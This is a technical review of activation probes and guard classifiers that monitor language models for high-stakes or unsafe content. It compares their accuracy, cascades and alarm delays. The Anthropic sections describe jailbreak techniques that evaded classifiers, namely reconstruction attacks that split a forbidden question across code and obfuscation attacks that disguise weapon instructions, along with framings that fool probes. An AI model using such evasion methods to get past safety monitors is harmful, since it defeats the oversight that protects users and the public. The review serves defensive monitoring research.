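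Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, concluded that the best pooling rule depends on the behaviour and the data. They reused the high-stakes training texts with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Chat models wrap each message in formatting tokens that are the same whatever the message says, and these made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. A mean-pooled probe gives each formatting token as much weight as a token from the message, so Bajwa and Poesio left the formatting tokens out.

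McKenzie and colleagues scored only finished texts, and a good ranking on those is evidently a poor guide to which rule to use in streaming. When Guan and colleagues scored replies while the model was still writing them, the maximum of rolling means did best among the probes, detecting 91% of unsafe replies with false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. Mean pooling detected about as many but raised false alarms on 8.1%, and attention pooling detected 82% with false alarms on 4.7%.

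### Concept scores and attention scores

The attention probe started out as a baseline in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025). The paper tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Earlier work had found that probes on these features beat ordinary probes. But the features had come from every token in the text, and Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the ordinary probes needed a better way to pool tokens.

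When the ordinary probes were given attention pooling and both methods could use either pooled or last-token versions, the share of datasets on which the sparse autoencoders did better fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. Much of their apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a probe that used only one token.

McKenzie and colleagues call the token score in their attention probe the concept score. Each token also has an attention score, which sets its weight. A token can push the verdict towards high stakes only if its concept score is high and its attention score is high compared with those of the other tokens.

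In the money-laundering prompt described earlier, the same words score high on both, while in the jammer prompt the stated research purpose outweighs the alarming word. Training adjusted the vectors behind both scores together, using one label for each text and no labels for individual words. A vector that gives weight to stated purposes presumably helped the probe match the text labels.

The team's hand-written test prompts suggest that this can backfire. Ethical-sounding language in an unethical request, such as a call for "responsible money laundering", could make the probe fail. Humour could also lower the score of a serious request, perhaps because the monitored model misinterpreted the intent. The probe's other failures included the false alarm over "emergency exit doors" and the harassment request hidden behind a Barcelona itinerary.

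The team wrote roughly 100 such prompts to find weaknesses and discussed them only as examples. The prompts show that these failures happen, but not how often they would happen in normal use or how hard they would be for an attacker to cause.

### Probes against prompted and fine-tuned classifiers

The competing classifiers were Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 1, 12 and 27 billion. For the prompted versions, the researchers gave the model the conversation and compared the probabilities it assigned to two answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes. This avoids the problem of a model refusing to answer. They tried four prompts for each model and chose between them using development data. For the fine-tuned versions, they replaced the model's final layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the same synthetic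 texts as the probes. They couldn't fine-tune the two largest models, so the largest fine-tuned classifier has 12 billion parameters.

The attention probe's average AUROC across the six test sets was 0.916, about the same as the classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, higher than those with 1 billion, and lower than the largest prompted models. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well, with 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B.

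The team calculates that the attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. This assumes that Llama 3.3 70B is already processing the conversation, so that obtaining its activations takes no extra computation.

The paper is less clear about how far the probe falls behind the best classifier, the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. It gives that model's average AUROC as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another, without explaining the difference. The probe scores lower than both figures, but the gap is about four times as large with the second.

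The probes compare less well with language models when false alarms have to be rare. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model 55%. The prompted Llama 3.1 8B, which the probe matches on AUROC, also did better than the probes at this rate. These percentages are rough because MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes test examples, so a single false alarm there means a rate of 2.3%. But Guan and colleagues found a similar weakness with unsafe replies. At a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, their mean-pooled probe caught 90% of unsafe replies and flagged 3.9% of safe ones, while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B caught 93% and flagged only 0.2%.

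McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the classifiers should block users on their own. They suggest using a probe as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20 to 40%, where it catches many more of the high-stakes cases. The second classifier would still have to read 20 to 40% of ordinary traffic, so the filter would reduce the whole system's computation by 60 to 80%, which is useful but far less than a factor of a million.

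Results on individual test sets also differed widely from the averages. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every classifier except the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. On Mental Health, they lost to nearly all of them, often because they flagged very short messages with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" The team also lists as a false alarm a post that mentions suicidal thoughts, then describes a way of venting and thanks people for reading. The probe's verdict on that post seems at least as defensible as GPT-4o's label.

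### A cascade around the median score

The team also combined the two kinds of monitor in a cascade. The probe scores every conversation, and a language model then reads only those whose scores seem most uncertain. The team selected conversations with scores near the median rather than near 0.5, because the probes tended to underestimate the stakes and so were not least reliable at 0.5.

Suppose the probe scores 1,000 conversations and there is enough compute for the language model to read 20% of them. The system ranks the conversations by probe score and sends those ranked 401 to 600 to the language model. For those 200 conversations, the final score is the average of the two monitors' scores. The other 800 keep the probe's score.

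With most of the classifiers, the cascade worked better than either monitor alone for the same amount of computation. A cascade that ran the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of conversations matched the AUROC of running that model on all of them. With the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the cascade didn't beat the classifier's best result, but it came close with much less computation.

Some of the gain comes from averaging. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B did worse than the probe on its own, but combining the two did better than the probe alone, so they must make partly different mistakes. However, adding the prompted Gemma 3 1B made the result much worse than the probe alone.

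The median rule depends heavily on the test sets being half high-stakes. In a balanced set, the median is likely to fall near the boundary between the two classes. If only 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, the middle 20% of scores would come almost entirely from ordinary conversations. The language model would recheck those, while the probe alone would classify the most suspicious ones. The team also tried sending the highest-scoring conversations to the language model and found that the median rule worked more consistently on their data, but they don't recommend it for a deployed system.

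Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade into a single probe. The probe starts with the usual weighted sum of activation values. If the result is still ambiguous, it adds terms that multiply those values together. On harmful prompts, this performed about as well as calculating all the terms every time, while using only slightly more compute than a linear probe.

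### What a few real examples add

The high-stakes probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts and 0.916 on the outside sets. A change of language seems to matter much less than a change of source. In a five-week project from January 2026, Ivan Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian, which the training data doesn't include. Without retraining, probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B lost only about 0.01 in average AUROC.

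McKenzie and colleagues tested how much real data would help by further training the probes, already trained on synthetic texts, on labelled examples from the same source as the test set, half of them high-stakes. They did this for the four sets that had spare examples. With 32 examples, average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256, it exceeded 0.97 and was higher than that of the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Even then, probes trained first on the synthetic texts did better than probes trained only on the 256 examples.

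The comparison favours the probe because the team didn't give the language-model classifiers the same examples. But it helps explain why Tillman and Mossing found that probes on GPT-4o could beat prompting given enough labelled data. Tillman and Mossing's training and test examples mostly came from the same source. McKenzie and colleagues also point to the work they put into their own prompts, whereas Tillman and Mossing say they made little effort to optimise theirs.

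Describing the real conversations to the models that write synthetic training data helps a probe more than adding more text does. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained softmax probes on Gemma 3 27B and tested them on the same four sets. When the language models writing the training texts were given only the definition of high stakes, 590 texts produced an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on which model wrote them. Adding a paragraph that described the kinds of conversation in the test sets raised the average to between 0.93 and 0.95. With that description, 80 texts came within 0.03 of the result for 590.

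ToolACE remained the hardest set, with an AUROC of 0.82 after 590 texts. McKenzie and colleagues had also struggled with it, which they attribute to missing context. For example, a routine request for a stock price becomes high-stakes if the assistant supplies live data to traders, and the conversation may not make that clear. But when Checkervarty trained probes on examples from the test sets themselves, the probes averaged 0.981 over the four sets, so ToolACE must have reached at least 0.92 even if the other three were perfect. The activations therefore contain most of what a probe needs to match the labels, but probes don't learn it from the synthetic texts.

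Even the set of 32 includes 16 high-stakes conversations, and real examples are harder to collect when the behaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether plentiful ordinary examples can make up for a shortage of rare ones, using spam and dishonest answers as the rare cases. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on hundreds or thousands of negative ones raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers. The benefit didn't fully carry over to a new source, as recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about three percentage points when they tested the email probes on text messages.

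## Judging unfinished replies with Qwen3Guard and Kelp

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers only on finished texts. Two systems from Alibaba, released in autumn 2025, show what changes when a reply must be judged while the model is still writing it. Qwen3Guard reads text and comes in a full-text and a streaming version, so comparing the two versions mostly shows the effect of timing. Kelp reads the chat model's activations. Both systems look for unsafe content in general, from violence to privacy violations, not only malicious intent.

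### Two versions of one guard model

Both versions of Qwen3Guard start from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the full-text version receives a safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation, and writes a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" is for cases on which reasonable policies differ. Developers can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

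The streaming version of Qwen3Guard uses two classification heads, small trained layers attached to the model's final layer, instead of generating text. One classifies the user's message at its last token. The other gives each token of the reply a probability of being safe, controversial or unsafe. To avoid false alarms, the system flags a reply only when it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial.

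These heads work much like probes, but they read the activations of the guard model, not those of the chat model it monitors. The guard can therefore monitor any chat model whose text it receives, even if that model's activations are unavailable. However, this requires a second language model to process every token. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) paired the smallest streaming guard with a chat model of the same size, on one GPU serving one user. The guard added 84 to 89% to the time per token and used about 2 GiB of memory. A probe on the chat model's activations added less than 2% to the time per token. The guard's relative overhead would be smaller with a much larger chat model.

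Using the full-text version to check a reply as it is generated would take far more computation. The Qwen team simulated this by resubmitting the whole reply so far after every 32 tokens. For a 1,024-token reply, the full-text version would read 16,896 tokens over 32 rounds, 16.5 times as many as the streaming version.

### From one label per reply to one per token

The reply head needs a label for every token, but the team's data had only one label per reply. For each reply labelled unsafe or controversial, they searched for the token at which it turned bad:

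1. They cut the reply off after a given token and had several language models continue it.
2. The full-text version of Qwen3Guard judged each completed reply. The token became a candidate if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judged the cut-off text alone, with instructions not to guess what would come next.

The first token to pass both tests gets the reply's label, as do all later tokens. Earlier tokens count as safe.

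The third step is needed because the second can place the boundary too early. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions and the reply opens with "Sure", nearly every continuation may be harmful, even though the word itself is not. *Predict, Don't React* deliberately omits the third step and trains its forecasting guard on the average harmfulness of the continuations.

A token's label after the boundary means that the reply has already become harmful, even if the token itself is harmless. This labeling suits a system that stops at the first alarm, but not one like Alfano and colleagues', whose score should fall during a refusal.

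Writing and judging so many continuations takes a lot of compute. Newer systems are designed to avoid this. *ADTGuard* (2026), for example, starts from reply-level labels and refines its token targets during training.

Training a monitor on where replies turn unsafe seems to make its alarms earlier more than it helps catch additional replies. Zibakhsh and colleagues built a monitor that reruns the chat model's upper layers with small trained changes, and used Qwen3Guard's streaming version to mark where unsafe training replies turned unsafe. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor caught 83.6% of unsafe test replies, with a median delay of 5 tokens. Without the marks, it caught 85.0%, with a median delay of 25 tokens. They tried this only once, so the small difference in detection means little, but the difference in delay is large.

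### How much accuracy the streaming version loses

The Qwen team reports results as F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. If precision is P and recall is R, F1 is 2PR/(P + R). A perfect classifier scores 100. These are the averages on English test sets:

| Model size | Replies, full-text version | Replies, streaming version | Prompts, full-text version | Prompts, streaming version |
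|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 | 90.0 | 88.3 |

The streaming version scores 1.9 to 2.8 points lower on replies. Judging early can't explain the whole gap, because the streaming version also does worse on prompts, which both versions read to the end before judging. Subtracting the gap on prompts from the gap on replies gives a rough estimate of 1.0 to 1.7 points lost to judging early. It is rough because the prompts and replies come from different test sets, and for each set the team used either strict or loose mode, whichever did better.

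The gap also looks small in outside tests. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, gives the 8-billion-parameter versions average F1 scores of 86.0 and 84.9 on replies, both in strict mode.

F1 doesn't hold false alarms at a fixed rate, and the results look much worse when that rate is limited. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that the smallest streaming guard caught 84.7% of unsafe replies with a 5% limit on false alarms, but only 61.0% with a 1% limit. The threshold set for the 5% limit flagged 8.6% of the harmless replies in another dataset. For the full-text version, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that the largest model in strict mode caught 66.3% of harmful replies at a 5% limit. This doesn't show that the full-text version is worse than the streaming one, because the test sets are different.

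### How soon the alarm comes

To measure delay, the Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in each of 813 unsafe replies. In about 86% of the replies, the first token flagged by the streaming version was in that sentence.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because, as *Predict, Don't React* notes in a footnote, the marked sentence is the first sentence of the reply in 91% of cases. A monitor that flagged the opening of every reply without reading it would have scored 91%. The 813 replies include no harmless ones, so the test would not have revealed that monitor's false alarms.

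The test by Zibakhsh and colleagues is more informative because they first set the threshold on harmless replies. At the 5% false-positive limit, the median alarm came 7 tokens after the unsafe passage began. At the 1% limit, it came after 17 tokens, and only 43% of the unsafe replies were first flagged inside the marked passage.

*Predict, Don't React* also tested the largest streaming guard on these replies, in strict mode and with its default rule. It flagged 89.9% of them by the end of the marked sentence, flagged 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. Most of its failures were therefore misses rather than late flags. The forecasting guard of the same size missed 4.9%.

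Harm that starts later is harder to locate. The Qwen team also tested 569 outputs that included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and informal. The alarm came within 128 tokens in only about 67% of these cases. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes SingStreamBench, a test set in which many replies have a long harmless opening before the unsafe part. In strict mode, the largest streaming guard had an AUROC of 0.868 for telling unsafe tokens from safe ones in the 210 hand-checked examples, compared with 0.955 on the dataset of Li, Sheng and colleagues.

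### Kelp's memory and how it learns

Kelp needs no second language model. Li and colleagues attach a module with 20 million parameters to the chat model. The module reads the activations from one layer and keeps a memory, a short vector that it updates at every token of the reply:

s_t = (1 − g_t) s_(t−1) + g_t c_t

Here s_t is the memory after token t, and c_t is a proposed new memory, which the module computes from the current activation and the old memory. The gate g_t contains numbers between 0 and 1. The update is an exponential moving average, except that the module computes a new weight at each token for every number in the memory. A strong warning sign can overwrite the memory at once, while an uninformative token leaves it nearly unchanged. A final layer turns the memory into a token score.

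The module starts with a memory computed from an attention-pooled summary of the user's prompt, rather than stepping through the prompt itself, which may be very long. It also pushes the memory a little further in the direction it just moved, which is meant to anticipate rising risk. During use, this extra push is only 1/2048 of the last change, so it can have little effect.

Kelp's training uses only one label per reply. It teaches Kelp to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the reply's label. For the tokens in between, it penalises any change between neighbouring scores and adds a second penalty for any fall in the harm score. Training therefore favours a single rise that lasts. For example, the successive scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 have changes totalling 1.2 and falls totalling 0.2, while 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 have changes totalling 0.8 and no falls.

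The penalty for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 is the same wherever it happens, though. The penalties make the verdicts consistent but don't indicate where the harm begins, so the module has to learn that by comparing many replies.

The assumption of a harmless opening seems fair for the replies Li and colleagues used. They had another model find the first harmful word, which was among the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples. Harm could still appear in the first sentence, since a sentence is usually longer than ten tokens.

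Their ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time, shows that accuracy at the end of a reply is a poor guide to accuracy in streaming. With the memory but ordinary training on the last token, the module had an F1 of 0.843 when only the last score counted, and 0.509 when any single token could raise the alarm. The new training method raised the streaming F1 to 0.833 and left the last-score F1 almost unchanged at 0.846. The method didn't work without the memory, as a simple last-token probe trained that way reached only 0.412 in streaming.

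### Kelp against guards that read the finished reply

Li and colleagues argue that a dataset for a streaming monitor should contain replies from the model it protects, whereas older datasets mostly contain replies from other models. To build their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, they had ten open models answer prompts from four safety datasets, two with text alone and two with images. A language model then labelled most of the resulting 268,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

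Kelp easily beat LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma2, two guard models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, as their developers had released them. But Kelp had trained on this benchmark's data and they had not. The fairer comparison is with versions that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data. These are the F1 scores for Kelp and the fine-tuned ShieldGemma2:

| Prompts from | Kelp, alarm at any token | ShieldGemma2, finished reply | ShieldGemma2, streaming |
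|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.798 |
| S-Eval | 0.924 | 0.927 | 0.881 |
| MMSafetyBench (images) | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.785 |
| FigStep (images) | 0.803 | 0.837 | 0.815 |

The guard that reads the whole reply scores 0.3 to 3.4 points higher than Kelp on all four benchmarks. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard trails its full-reply version by about as much, even though Kelp is hundreds of times smaller. When ShieldGemma2 also streams, Kelp scores higher on three of the four. However, the fine-tuned LlamaGuard3 scored 0.888 on WildGuard when streaming, well above Kelp.

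Li and colleagues also compared Kelp with the largest Qwen3Guard models on three public datasets. Kelp beat the streaming version on two of them and scored 0.1 to 2.1 points below the full-text version's better mode on all three.

In 2026, the SingProbe team tested Kelp's training method on Ant Group's model Ling-3.0-flash, but with a different module in place of Kelp's memory. It ranked whole replies by harmfulness better than any other method they tried, with an average AUROC of 0.991. Its AUROC for locating harm by token was 0.919, lower than the 0.948 of the method that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use. This is consistent with Kelp's training penalty, which doesn't depend on where the score rises. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored lower than both methods, with 0.964 for whole replies and 0.889 for tokens.

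Other results favour the guard model over probes. Zibakhsh and colleagues tested SingProbe, the Ant Group team's probe, on the small model Qwen3-0.6B. On the Qwen team's 813 replies, SingProbe caught 71.8% at the 5% limit, while the streaming guard caught 84.7%. But SingProbe beat the same guard on SingStreamBench. Each system does better on its own makers' test, so it is still unclear which kind of monitor is more accurate in streaming.

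### How much of a harmful reply gets out

The two original papers both report low latency but measure it differently. Li and colleagues measure computing time. Kelp lengthens the generation of 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, adding about 0.42 milliseconds per token. The Qwen team measures how far the reply has progressed when the monitor raises the alarm. A monitor could need almost no computing time and still raise the alarm 200 tokens late. StreamGuardBench doesn't mark where harm begins, so Kelp's results on it can't show how many harmful tokens a user would see.

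A rough calculation for Qwen3Guard assumes a 300-token reply that turns harmful at token 21, which makes 280 tokens harmful. If a full-text classifier checks the reply only after it has been shown, the user sees all 280, however accurate the classifier is. With a streaming guard that has a delay of 7 tokens, the user sees 7 harmful tokens, or 2.5%. With a delay of 17 tokens, the user sees about 6%.

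Those figures apply only to replies that the guard catches. If all harmful replies look like this one and every alarm comes at the median delay that Zibakhsh and colleagues measured, the guard misses 15.3% of the replies at the 5% false-alarm limit, and about 17% of all harmful text reaches users. At the 1% limit, it misses 39% of the replies, and about 43% of the text reaches users. Removing the delay would lower the 17% only to 15.3%. When the delay is already this short, catching more replies matters far more than catching them a few tokens sooner, though a few tokens can be enough for a slur or somebody's phone number.

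A developer can also hold back the whole reply until the full-text classifier has judged it. The user then sees no part of the replies it flags, and the classifier is probably a little more accurate. But at the speed in Kelp's test, the user would wait 6.6 seconds to see any of a 300-token reply, and almost 23 seconds for one of 1,024 tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a guard checks the reply one sentence at a time while the model continues to write. The paper argues that judging single tokens leads to frequent false alarms because they carry too little meaning for stable verdicts.

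## Anthropic's jailbreak probes and exchange classifier

Qwen3Guard and Kelp screen for unsafe content in general, while Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic pays people to try to get past them. Its researchers described three stages of this work between January 2025 and January 2026. The first stage used two language models that read text, and the last used a probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a single language model.

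### One classifier for the prompt and another for the reply

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules that separates harmless topics, such as the properties of household chemicals, from harmful ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote prompts and replies covering the list. The team added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak templates, then fine-tuned two language models on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the reply without the prompt and scores it at every token, so the system can stop the reply partway.

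The output classifier had to predict the label of the whole reply from every prefix. Training on the highest score so far matches live use but can be unstable, so the team started with the latest score and shifted gradually to the highest over the first three quarters of training.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. The team focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, so help with one or two is of limited use. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One attacker seemed to succeed, but a bug had let them receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply.

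The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it. A revised version, with classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. People eventually broke this generation of classifiers, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty.

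### Reusing the model's own computation

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a way to avoid most of the added computation. They studied only prompts, partly because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. An input classifier also reads the same text as the main model, so the two can share computation.

Their training data was an early version of the synthetic data from the first paper, about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions in various disguises, some of which the training data didn't include. Another 2,500 came from people attacking the earlier classifiers. The harmless test prompts included many that merely sound harmful, so false alarms were more common than they would be in normal use.

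The team compared the probes with separate classifiers from the same model family, which cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run as the main model. They trained one set of probe weights on mean-pooled activations and tested it in two ways, with the mean and with the largest exponential moving average (EMA) of the token probabilities. They also tried a probe that reads the last token of an added question, and a method that retrains a copy of the main model's final layer while sharing all the earlier ones. The ranking uses log-space AUROC:

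| Method | Illustrative added cost | Accuracy compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with mean pooling | 0.1% | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with largest EMA | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | about the same as the EMA probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | level with or slightly above the 25% classifier |

The difference between the first two rows comes entirely from pooling, because the weights are the same. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one.

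The retrained layer matched some separate classifiers on new attacks, even though it did much worse than they did on data like its training set. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think it generalises better because it is built on a larger model. If they are right, anyone who compares these methods only on data like the training set will underestimate the ones that reuse a large model.

The comparison may also somewhat understate how well the separate classifiers can perform. The team trained each small model on an amount of data proportional to its size, but a company that wanted a classifier that was cheap to run could train a small model for much longer.

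The EMA probe and the retrained layer can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, with the largest classifier as the second. These cascades used less than a tenth of the compute that the largest classifier used alone, without a significant loss of accuracy. Some were even slightly more accurate, because the first stage removed more of the largest classifier's false alarms than of its correct alarms.

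However, nobody had tried to fool these probes. The attacks in the test set targeted a different model with different defences. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

### Why reading the reply alone failed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented the third paper at ICLR 2026. It begins with two kinds of attack that got past the separate input and output classifiers.

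In a reconstruction attack, the user hides the pieces of a forbidden question in something that looks harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a program whose functions each return one word of the question. The user asks the model to put the words together and answer, so the question never appears in one piece in the text that the input classifier reads.

In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply. In one example, the user asks for a riddle explaining how to make hydrochloric acid, and the model gives instructions with poetic names for the ingredients. Other attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The output classifier can recognise some disguises, such as a standard text encoding, from the reply alone. But if only the prompt explains what the substitute names mean, a classifier that reads only the reply cannot decode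 them.

These disguises make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly in normal use, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. The team found the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

The exchange classifier closes this gap by reading the prompt and the reply together. It first classifies the prompt alone, then the exchange so far after each batch of tokens the model writes. Reading the reply also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model often reassembles the hidden question there in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. The team didn't need a new training method, because their standard input classifier worked well when they gave it the reply too.

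A probe on the reply's tokens already has the prompt as context, whereas a text classifier has to process the prompt again. The exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, used about 50% more compute than the previous pair of classifiers, in which the output classifier was a smaller model.

Anthropic again paid people to attack both systems, this time to get answers to eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older system with 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier with 226,000. The rate was about half as high for the exchange classifier, at 0.0089 per thousand queries compared with 0.0187.

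The reduction is plausible, but the counts are too small to establish it. If both systems were equally vulnerable and each query had the same independent chance of success, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. The discovery times also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while the only attack to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

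### A cascade of two text classifiers

To reduce compute, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first run a smaller exchange classifier on all traffic. It passes about 10% to a second classifier, which is about three times as large and fine-tuned from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The team set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks.

This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from the newer second-stage classifier, which alone used a third as much compute as the old one. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade.

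Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. No attack from the bounty program got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

The first stage is small, but it accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it reads all the traffic. A probe accurate enough to take over the screening could remove nearly all of that compute.

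### A training loss that mostly ignores the harmless opening

The probe is linear and reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 at once, as one long vector for each token.

Each training exchange has only one label, which would normally push the probe towards uncertainty about harmless openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the training. They average the token scores over windows of 16 tokens, then give more weight to the penalties from the windows that look most harmful:

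L = Σ w_t ℓ_t, where w_t = e^(m_t/τ) / Σ_j e^(m_j/τ)

Here m_t is the mean score of the window ending at token t, and ℓ_t is the usual penalty for that score given the label of the whole exchange. The temperature τ is 1. The sum starts at the first full window.

The effect is easy to calculate for exchange B, the earlier example with four harmless tokens scoring −3 followed by four harmful ones scoring 1.5. With a window of 4 instead of 16, it has five full windows. The label is "harmful", so the penalty for a window with mean m is log(1 + e^(−m)):

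| Window ends at token | Mean score | Penalty | Equal weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | 3.05 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 5 | −1.875 | 2.02 | 0.2 | 0.023 |
| 6 | −0.75 | 1.14 | 0.2 | 0.071 |
| 7 | 0.375 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.678 |

The loss is about 1.39 (6.93/5) with equal weights and about 0.40 with softmax weights. The only window without harmful tokens contributes 44% of the first loss and less than 6% of the second.

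Scoring the harmless opening even lower now slightly reduces the softmax-weighted loss. Suppose the first token of B drops from −3 to −7. Only the first window changes, and its mean falls to −4. The equally weighted loss rises from 1.39 to 1.58, so training with that loss would discourage the change. The softmax-weighted loss falls from 0.403 to 0.393 because the window's weight shrinks faster than its penalty grows.

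The loss is low only if at least some part of a harmful exchange scores high, so rating everything as harmless doesn't work. If every token in a harmful exchange scored −3, all the windows would have the same weight and the loss would be 3.05.

For harmless exchanges, the weighting has the opposite effect. If B's scores came from an exchange labeled harmless, the loss would be 0.64 with equal weights and 1.38 with softmax weights, because a confident false alarm dominates the softmax-weighted loss. This makes sense for a system in which one flag stops the rest of the reply.

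The window keeps this weighting from concentrating on single words. In exchange A, where one alarming word scores 5 and the other seven tokens score −3, the softmax-weighted loss without a window would be about 5.0, nearly all of it from that word. With a window of 4, the loss is 0.29. However, He and colleagues argue that probes trained this way still rely on isolated words.

McKenzie and colleagues also used softmax weights, but they used them to combine the scores into one overall score, then calculated a single penalty. Anthropic calculates a penalty for each window and uses the weights to combine the penalties. Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces both the window and the weights.

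### What each part of the probe contributes

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the attackers had contributed to the training data. Each monitor's threshold flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

The probe did worst when the team trained it without windows or softmax weights. Adding either one improved it, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. The combination also beat the first paper's method, which gradually shifts training to the highest score so far.

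Exchange B illustrates one possible reason for that last result. Its mean score per window rises throughout, so the highest score so far is always the latest. Training on the highest score so far would therefore give the same loss as equal weights, 1.39, and penalise the harmless opening just as heavily.

Using fewer layers also made the probe worse. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Other choices mattered less. Training on more than about a quarter of the exchanges didn't help. The team used probabilities of harm from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 as labels, but the original yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

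On its own, the probe stopped more attacks than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly as many as the larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Because both are exchange classifiers, all three monitors had access to the whole conversation so far, which makes this a cleaner comparison between activations and text than most. The result suggests that a linear probe loses very little performance when its training suits streaming.

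The result has three qualifications. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, even though all the monitors flagged the same share of ordinary conversations. The attacks were recordings, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. The team also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor raised an alarm at any point in the reply, even after harmful text had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how many attacks succeeded.

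### Combining the probe with a text classifier

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's score stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped much less, even though the smaller one takes far more compute to run than the probe.

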